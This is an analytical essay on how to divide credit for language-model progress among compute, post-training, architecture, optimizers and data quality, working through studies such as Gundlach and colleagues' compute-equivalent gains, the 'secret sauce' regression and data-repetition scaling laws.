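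Ivanov then fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × date

The equation fits well (R² = 0.90), and its estimate of c is 6.9 points a year. If two of these models had base models with the same loss, the equation predicts that one released a year later would score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Ivanov divides 6.9 by 13.3 to estimate that progress at a fixed loss runs at 52 percent of the full rate, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent.

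The 52 percent figure is far from the 97 percent for GPT-4o and o3, but the two are consistent because OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, while open-weight developers improved their base models and their post-training together. But 52 percent isn't a fixed share either. The equation assumes that a year of progress after pretraining adds the same number of points at every level of loss. If it adds more to strong base models, c is an average over the 19 models that happened to exist. The date also captures every improvement that loss doesn't measure, including more compute for answering. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to closed models whose developers had to stop improving pretraining, and that caution seems justified.

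### How an index weights its benchmarks

Someone who prefers the index to loss still needs to know what goes into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. Because each benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, the researchers combined around 40 of them, using scores from around 200 models, and assumed that a single number can represent each model's capability.

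The approach comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Epoch AI uses this form for individual questions in a related mathematics index:

chance that model i answers question j correctly = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's capability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is its slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. A steep slope means the chance rises quickly as capability passes that point. In the ECI, whole benchmarks replace questions, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This only shifts and stretches the scale evenly, so it doesn't affect the shares.

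The slopes and difficulties matter more, because they determine how strongly each benchmark pulls on a model's score. In the standard model, the information that a question provides about capability is

a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a correct answer. Doubling the slope makes a question count four times as much. A question that a model gets right 98 percent of the time counts only about a thirteenth as much as an equally steep one that it gets right half the time. So the effective weights change as models improve. The ECI compares older models mostly on benchmarks that newer models have since mastered, and it compares newer models on harder ones.

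An invented example shows how an index's weights affect the shares. The index is a weighted average of a model's log-odds on two benchmarks, a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Scale adds 2 to the log-odds on the knowledge test and 1 on the mathematics test. Post-training adds nothing on the knowledge test and 3 on the mathematics test. Scale and post-training do not interact.

| Weight on knowledge | Weight on mathematics | Gain from scale | Gain from post-training | Post-training's share |
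|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 64% |

Post-training's share more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the models and the effects are the same. So even when causes don't interact and their effects add perfectly on every benchmark, they have no single set of shares unless those effects are in the same proportion everywhere.

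Real measures differ in this way. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four of them: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete according to METR, a mathematics index, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On the first three, reasoning models brought a jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also cautions that the test might have missed a break, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is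 easiest to apply. Reasoning might well play a smaller role in gains on an index with more essays or legal advice.

### The "secret sauce" study

The most detailed attempt to divide credit among existing models is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. The researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They then fitted this equation:

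ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score corrected for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and the model term is whatever remains unexplained. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by β = 0.79.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores, developers for 14 percent, and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. These shares come from a Shapley calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could enter the equation. Compute's share rises to 45 percent when only the 122 models from major developers are included, so the percentages depend on which models are in the population,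 as Lewontin would have expected.

The study also compares two pairs of models, and the shares depend on the level of capability. One pair is the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The other pair holds capability roughly constant by comparing Google's Flan-UL2, an early model that scored just over 15 percent, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest later model from a major developer to do so. The table gives each term's contribution to the change in log-odds.

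| | Best models | Smallest models above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute's share of the gain is 116 percent. Below the frontier, its contribution is negative, because Minitron used only a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute. The total there is only 0.1, so the shares would be hundreds of percent, both positive and negative, and reporting them would not make sense. Both columns come from the same equation and coefficients. They differ because frontier developers increased compute by a factor of 5,000, while the developers of small models reduced it.

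To summarize the frontier result, Mertens and colleagues divide each model's score rather than the difference between two scores, and find that scale explains 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Their conclusion that scale drives the frontier follows from either calculation, but the compute figures for the large proprietary models deserve some caution because they are outside estimates. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the estimated compute, scale's contribution would be 2.1 with the same coefficients, and the model term would shrink from −1.3 to about −0.5. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from these estimates, scale remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier.

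The value of compute may also change with model size. The equation assumes one β for all models, but the researchers fitted it separately to the larger and smaller halves of the major developers' models. A tenfold increase in compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. If the lower figure applies to the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, scale contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or 68 percent, instead of 116 percent.

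The estimate of shared progress is even more sensitive to model size. The study converts a period effect δ into a compute-equivalent gain with the formula 10^(δ/β). For the whole sample, the gain between the first period and the last is 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. For the larger models it is about 51, and for the smaller ones 1.7. With only 61 models in each half, both numbers are very uncertain, and the period effect for the small models could easily be zero. But they show how much the 7.5 depends on treating models of all sizes alike. The study found no significant change in β over time, but that check does not address differences by model size.

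### Mathematics and training for the test

Mertens and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro study on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Shared progress was a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on MATH Level 5. Individual models also differed more on MATH Level 5. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 186 times as effectively as one at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Scale's share of the best model's performance rose over time on MMLU-Pro but fell slightly on MATH Level 5, from 75 to 73 percent. The researchers suspect that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics.

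Other evidence fits this suspicion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* re-estimates the highest scores that models tend to reach at each level of compute. These scores changed over time on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but stayed stable on four other benchmarks. On those four, the top scores show little improvement in developers' methods.

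A developer can improve a model's score on a test without cheating by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems to the training data. Adding the actual test questions would be cheating, or at least contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lends support to this by comparing more than fifty base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, released before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

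They then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on the same worked problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage essentially vanished on both benchmarks. The simplest explanation is that the newer models had already trained on similar material, and the older ones caught up once they had too.

This makes "algorithmic progress" on a benchmark hard to interpret. Before the extra practice, an analyst would credit newer methods with 17 points on GSM8K, and after it with roughly none. Both figures are correct, but the first matters to a customer who wants a model that solves such problems today, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether pretraining now produces more adaptable models. The experiment covers older models and only a few kinds of test, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since then has the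 same source. But the same problem could also affect comparisons of data. In Patel and Han's grid, for example, a filter that favored exam-like web pages would raise OLMES scores more than general ability.

### Does a general factor rescue the shares?

A good objection to much of this is that one general factor may lie behind most benchmark scores. If so, perhaps we can divide up the gain in that factor and treat the differences between benchmarks as noise. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that a single component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in models' scores across a set of standard benchmarks.

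With only one factor, this works. In the item response model, a model's log-odds on benchmark j are

aⱼ × (θ − bⱼ)

If scale raises capability θ by 2 and post-training then raises it by 1, the log-odds gains on benchmark j are 2aⱼ and aⱼ. The benchmark's slope and difficulty both cancel, so scale's share is two thirds on every benchmark. With a general factor, the shares therefore don't depend on the choice of benchmark, provided that we work in log-odds and that each cause affects scores only through θ.

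The second condition is the weak point, because a strong general factor among models is not evidence for it. In an invented example, many models differ greatly in scale, which affects a knowledge test and a mathematics test equally. The differences in scale alone give the log-odds on each test a standard deviation of 3. Half the models at every scale also have post-training, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds on the knowledge test and 2 on the mathematics test. The correlation between the two tests is 0.97, and a single factor accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in standardized scores. If a developer adds post-training to a model and also scales it up enough to add 2 to the log-odds on each test, post-training's share of the gain is 20 percent on the knowledge test and 50 percent on the mathematics test. The factor is strong because the models differ so much in scale, so its strength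 is little evidence of how post-training affects each test.

This seems to happen in practice. GPT-4.5 and o3 rank in opposite orders on loss and on the index because OpenAI improved them by different means. Across several generations, though, loss still tracks how good models seem in real use remarkably well, as Raschka observes. Ho, Denain and colleagues themselves call the assumption of a single capability number "over-simplified" and note that developers can optimize a model for particular benchmarks without improving it overall.

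The reply works best when the models are many generations apart and the later one is better at nearly everything, because most reasonable indices will then agree on the size of the gain. It works worst when the causes improve different abilities, as scale and reinforcement learning probably do. Even a perfect general factor would not determine how to divide the gains that come from interactions between causes.

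## Why gains from architecture and algorithms depend on compute

In the invented example, post-training was worth more on a large model than on a small one. New architectures and training algorithms can also be worth more on larger models, and researchers have measured loss curves for the most important ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of old and new designs and compared how fast their losses fell as compute grew. They have since revised the paper, and its current totals differ from those in earlier versions and in commentary on them.

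### The gain as a function of compute

The main comparison is between the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The Transformer, which underlies today's language models, can look back at every earlier token directly.

No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss remains however much compute a developer spends. Gundlach and colleagues put this irreducible loss at 1.9. The rest, the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose it is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one. Give the old method C FLOP, and let C′ be the compute that the new method needs to reach the same loss:

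A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of C to C′:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

Gundlach and colleagues call this the CEG function. If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute, so any single figure for it holds at only one scale.

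For the LSTM they found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067, and for a modern Transformer B = 86.2 and b = 0.093. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, the formula gives a gain of roughly 360x. In that calculation C is the old method's compute. The definition of k used so far holds the new method's compute fixed instead, and the same algebra then gives

k(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

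which is roughly 3,600x at the same budget. Both answers are right. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using a 360th of the compute, but an LSTM would need 3,600 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the gain did not depend on scale, the two numbers would be equal.

These figures are only illustrative because the published exponents are rounded. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.001 in either direction, with everything else fixed, moves the 360x figure to about 210x or 630x.

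### The experiments and the extrapolated total

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All trained on the same web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At a loss of 5.3, which a modern Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much.

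A third set of models, called the Retro Transformer, used the components of an early Transformer. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so most of the change in slope came with the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Replacing the modern optimizer, AdamW, with the older SGD also made little difference to the slope.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a new way to divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and coauthors recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model, with the number of parameters growing in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and coauthors, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6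 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than training models to measure it. They assumed the Chinchilla equation for loss is correct and worked out how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where Kaplan's rule makes models too small, and almost nothing at 10¹⁹, where the two rules nearly agree. Above that, Kaplan's rule makes models too large, and the gain rises to 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46x at 10²⁵.

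For 2023 compute, the total has three factors:

- 352x for the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7x for the Chinchilla rebalancing
- 2.6x for improvements that the researchers treat as independent of scale

The product is about 3,360x. In log terms, the scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of it, with 72 percent from the Transformer and 16 percent from the rebalancing. The 352x figure is close to the 360x above only by coincidence. The 352x figure applies to an older Transformer with badly divided compute, and it matches a calculation that holds the new method's compute fixed. On that basis, the rounded fit for the Retro Transformer gives about 1,400x, or about 380x after dividing by 3.7.

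Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress could be worth only about 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32x they attribute to a decade of better hardware. A small developer and a large one could therefore gain very different amounts from the same innovations. The 3,360x is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could account for the difference.

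The total differs between versions of the study. The 2026 ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 6,930x. Forethought describes an earlier version with a gain of 21,400x, which falls to 155x if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. The earlier total is larger partly because that version extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, which the research team's linkpost, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, puts at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. On the current fits, that extra compute would raise the total to only about 8,000x, so revisions to the analysis must account for much of the difference.

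### The same gap in loss and in compute

The fitted curves also give real counterparts to four cells of the invented table, with one change of architecture and one change of scale.

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the LSTM | 5.26 | 3.21 |
| Loss of the modern Transformer | 4.70 | 2.66 |
| Gap in loss | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Extra compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer | 15x | 3,600x |

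The Transformer lowers loss by about 0.55 at either scale, so architecture and compute hardly interact at these two points when the gain is measured in loss. But the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of more than 200 when measured in compute. Both results hold because the LSTM's curve flattens, so the same reduction in loss requires far more compute at the right of the table than at the left.

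Architecture's share of the gain therefore depends on the unit. Going from the small LSTM to the large Transformer lowers loss by 2.61, and architecture accounts for about 21 percent of that, whichever change comes first. In log compute, its share is 12 percent if the developer changes the architecture before scaling up, and 37 percent if the developer scales up first. Loss avoids this dependence on order here, but choosing it for that reason would be hard to defend in general, since the gap in loss between the architectures is larger between these two points (about 0.64 at 10¹⁹ FLOP) and should shrink beyond them.

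Architecture and compute may also interact in a way that no change of unit can remove. The two fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better model. This crossing is outside the range of the experiments, so the fits alone are weak evidence for it. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Droppo and Elibol in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

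### Why separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to test whether the gains from separate improvements multiply. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Replacing rotary encoding, a way of representing each token's position, increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The factor was 1.17 for using an older activation function and 1.87 for normalizing signals after each block instead of before it. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

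If such gains multiply, the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, which combines four older components. The measured factor was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an analogy. A Model T engine might run far worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in the original, because the other parts do not suit it. Someone who tested every part this way would overestimate how much each one had contributed to the improvement of cars. Optimizers and architectures can be mismatched in a similar way. The Adam optimizer makes Transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

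The car analogy implies that the improvements reinforce each other, since a modern engine is worth more in a modern car. As in the invented example, the separate losses therefore exceed the true gain. Adding each component to the Retro Transformer would probably have produced separate gains that were too small. The paper calls the combined gains "sub-multiplicative," which could wrongly suggest that the improvements overlap and make one another redundant.

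The size of the effect is uncertain. The LSTM comparison does not independently confirm it, because it includes the same four changes plus one further step of about 6x, and its shortfall is nearly the same. The measured factors of 1.33 and 7.9 also come from curves fitted across many model sizes. In a comparison of individual training runs, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. Some interaction remains, but it is much weaker.

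Sanderson and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, adding improvements to a simple baseline. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps, and measured how many steps each version needed to reach the baseline's final loss. In the smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a GPU) multiply to 3.65x, and the three together gave 3.48x. In the larger model, the product was 1.92x and the joint gain 1.80x. Multiplying the gains works well here, though they overlap slightly. The two studies tested different components, so their results don't conflict, but one successful test of multiplication is weak evidence that it will work for another set of changes.

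### Improvements that need compute and improvements that do not

Sanderson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. They distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear only with more compute. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, was worth a 20x to 50x increase in compute. The lower figure comes from comparing the smaller Transformer in the 2017 paper, trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the best earlier English-to-French translation model, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. At the same Transformer budget, the rounded fits from Gundlach and colleagues give about 90x against an LSTM. Both estimates could be right, because they compare the Transformer with different older models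 on different tasks.

Their own experiments gave these compute-equivalent gains:

| Change to the baseline | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |

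Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention looks at only some earlier tokens. The researchers classify both as compute-dependent, which fits the finding that both slowed the small model's learning but were roughly neutral in the larger one. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the advances available to a developer with few chips would be worth little at the frontier.

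I would be cautious about either trend, though.

The two model sizes are close together, and 50,000 steps is about a twelfth of a full training run for the larger model. The larger model's reported gain of 0.96 from sparse attention is also inconsistent with its losses. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542, so it must have reached the baseline's final loss before the end of training. By the study's definition, its gain should be above 1.

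### The choice of reference model

When gains depend on scale, even the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute but no change to the algorithm, the model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year. With the rounded exponents, the gain k grows as C^0.39, so compute that rises about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce this growth.

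The Transformers in their calculation are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers assume that these models have a constant 2x advantage over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for each token. Measured against a dense Transformer, the same sequence of models therefore shows a gain that stays at 2x from year to year.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63 percent describes how quickly an LSTM would fall behind, and the other figure is zero because the developer has discovered nothing new. If all gains were independent of scale, changing the reference would multiply every year's figure by the same constant, so the growth rate would stay the same.

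*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives a simpler example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then change nothing except compute. An analyst who measures against the LSTM will find a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over seven years, or about 39 percent a year, although the algorithm stayed the same.

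Crediting the whole tenfold improvement to compute would be equally misleading, because the same scaling would not have improved the LSTM as much.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The weakest part of the 3,360x estimate is how far it extrapolates. A budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 65,000 times larger than the largest Transformer run in the experiments. To find the LSTM that matches a 2023 Transformer, the researchers must extend the LSTM curve even further, to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is some 200 million times beyond the data.

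The power laws fit the experiments very well, with an R² of at least 0.98, but that is weak evidence that they hold so far outside the experiments' range. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total gain is to the exponents by changing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's by 25 percent in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second method also changes the losses at the scales they measured, so the first is the fairer test. In every case the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain, so the claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is much better supported than the estimate of the total.

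The researchers also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. They searched for the best learning rate at 11 model sizes, using short runs with 5 percent of the usual data, but could not tune every other setting at every scale. The models also read sequences of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens. Longer sequences might help the LSTM, or they might help the Transformer more, since using long contexts is one of its main advantages.

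Poor tuning of the baseline can exaggerate an optimizer's gain at small scale and hide how the real gain changes with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examines a change to weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, in the optimizer Muon. At small scale, tuning the ordinary version captured almost all of the reported benefit, and comparisons without that tuning overstated the gain about tenfold. The small advantage that remained grew with model size, although this trend rests on three sizes, two of them with a single run per setting.

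### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

The constant 2x for mixture-of-experts models is the most disputed number in the study. These models replace some layers of a Transformer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without using much more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x from earlier publications and did not test it.

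Researchers have disagreed about whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows or shrinks with scale. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) concludes that it shrinks as models get larger, though it should remain positive up to at least 900 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the advantage grows, estimating that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor passes 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

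Much of the disagreement comes from what each team held fixed. The 2022 study trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of data grow with compute and also varied the size of the experts. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) combines both patterns in one equation, in which the benefit of experts falls as the model grows if the amount of data is fixed, but rises with more data if the model size is fixed. A developer who increases both in the best proportion gets a benefit that rises with compute.

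This explains the direction of the trend but not its size. Ludziejewski and colleagues give the example of a 40 percent saving in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of about 1.7, which is far below the earlier 20x. The two studies share several researchers, but the later one used fewer, larger experts.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, offer the best direct test at a larger scale. They trained more than 300 models, fitted an equation for the advantage, and predicted a factor of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. They then trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by only about 0.01, although the dense model used about seven times the compute. This result supports the predicted sevenfold advantage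 at that scale, but it does not test whether the advantage grows with compute. The estimated growth, roughly 26 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, comes from the fitted equation.

If 7x is right, using it instead of 2x raises the total from 3,360x to almost 12,000x and increases the scale-dependent share. Growth against dense Transformers would also no longer be zero. With compute growing 3.5-fold a year, an advantage that grows by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute would grow by about 13 percent a year, even without a new algorithm. Forethought argues on similar grounds that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale-dependent improvements. That seems likely, but how much they understate it is very uncertain, because estimates at the same budget range from 1.7x to 20x.

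### Whether new designs can still change the exponent

The move from the LSTM to the Transformer may have been exceptional. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that current language models all share the same scaling exponents, and that changes to architecture and data alter only the coefficients. They attribute the exponents to general features of these models, which make reducible loss fall in inverse proportion to width, to depth, and to the cube root of training time. When a developer divides compute among these three in the best way, reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), where C is compute.

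If Liu and Gore are right, a equals b in the CEG function for any two such models, and the gain is a constant, (A/B)^(1/b). Improvements within the current family would then multiply compute by the same factor at every scale, at least for large and well-trained models. They find that their laws fit several published families of models, but present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Measured exponents for Transformers vary. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 and cite 0.154 from the Chinchilla study, which used different data and a different tokenizer.

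Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a direct counterexample. They add layers to a Transformer partway through training, so the model uses less compute early on and is deeper at the end. They fitted a separate recipe for each architecture to avoid mistaking poor tuning for a difference in scaling. The growing model had a gain of 1.55x over a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8x at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run at the larger budget used eight times the compute of any run in the fit, and its result still matched the predicted curve. They project a gain of 2.7x at 10²⁵ FLOP.

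This is good evidence that the gain grows over the range tested, but weaker evidence that the exponent changes permanently, because a gain can rise for a while and then level off. Liu and Gore's laws apply only to large models, so they would be consistent with a temporary rise.

Gains from better optimizers may also depend on compute. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares two versions of Muon with the standard AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters. The ordinary version saved about 10 percent, while one that fixes the size of the model's weights saved 20 to 30 percent, and its lead grew with longer training. These gains depend on the amount of data per parameter as well as total compute.

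Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. But its advantage over a standard Transformer trained in the same way was only 1.8x. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from other differences between a 2020 model and a 2026 one, though this split is rough because the 1.8x refers to loss and the 20x to benchmarks. A reader who saw only the GPT-3 comparison could easily credit the new architecture with the whole 20x gain.

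## Why the value of better data changes with scale

New architectures often help more as compute grows, but a strict data filter may help a small training run a great deal, help a larger one less, and harm a very large one.

### What repeated text is worth

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where many pages are spam, menus or product listings. A filter scores the pages and keeps the best ones. This raises the average quality of the text but shrinks the corpus, so a long enough training run has to go through it again, and a model learns less from text it has already seen.

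Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and a filter that keeps the best tenth, or 100 billion. A training run of 50 billion tokens can use only filtered text without repeating any. A run of 2 trillion tokens would have to go through the filtered text 20 times, but the whole pool only twice.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed a formula for what the extra passes are worth. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, and assumed that each pass teaches a fixed fraction less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), the whole run is worth this many fresh tokens:

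D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* controls how slowly the value of repeated data fades. They estimated it at 15.4, which means each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the last. Four passes over the same data are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh data, and no number of repeated passes can be worth more than 16.4 fresh ones. In one of their comparisons, a model trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

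The formula gives these values for the invented filter:

| Tokens in the run | Filtered text is worth | Whole pool is worth | Break-even quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 50 billion (under 1 pass) | 50 billion (under 1 pass) | 1.0 |
| 2 trillion | 1.19 trillion (20 passes) | 1.97 trillion (2 passes) | 1.7 |
| 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion (100 passes) | 7.81 trillion (10 passes) | 4.8 |

The last column shows how many ordinary tokens one filtered token must be worth for the filter to help. If a filtered token is worth 1.5 ordinary ones, the filter has the same effect as having 50 percent more data in the shortest run and 9 percent less in the 2-trillion-token run. The ranking of the two datasets therefore reverses with scale, and no change of unit can remove this kind of interaction.

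Newer work suggests that repeated text can lose value faster than this. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) points out a noticeable gap between the formula's predictions and the original measurements. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. The second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text. But the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The older formula puts that point at about 25 passes. Part of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which reduces the harm from repetition.

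They also found that the cost depends on model size. Compared with fresh text at equal compute, repetition raised loss by

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

Training a model twice as large on the same text, for the same number of passes over the text, takes roughly twice the training compute. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on general web text stayed near 4.

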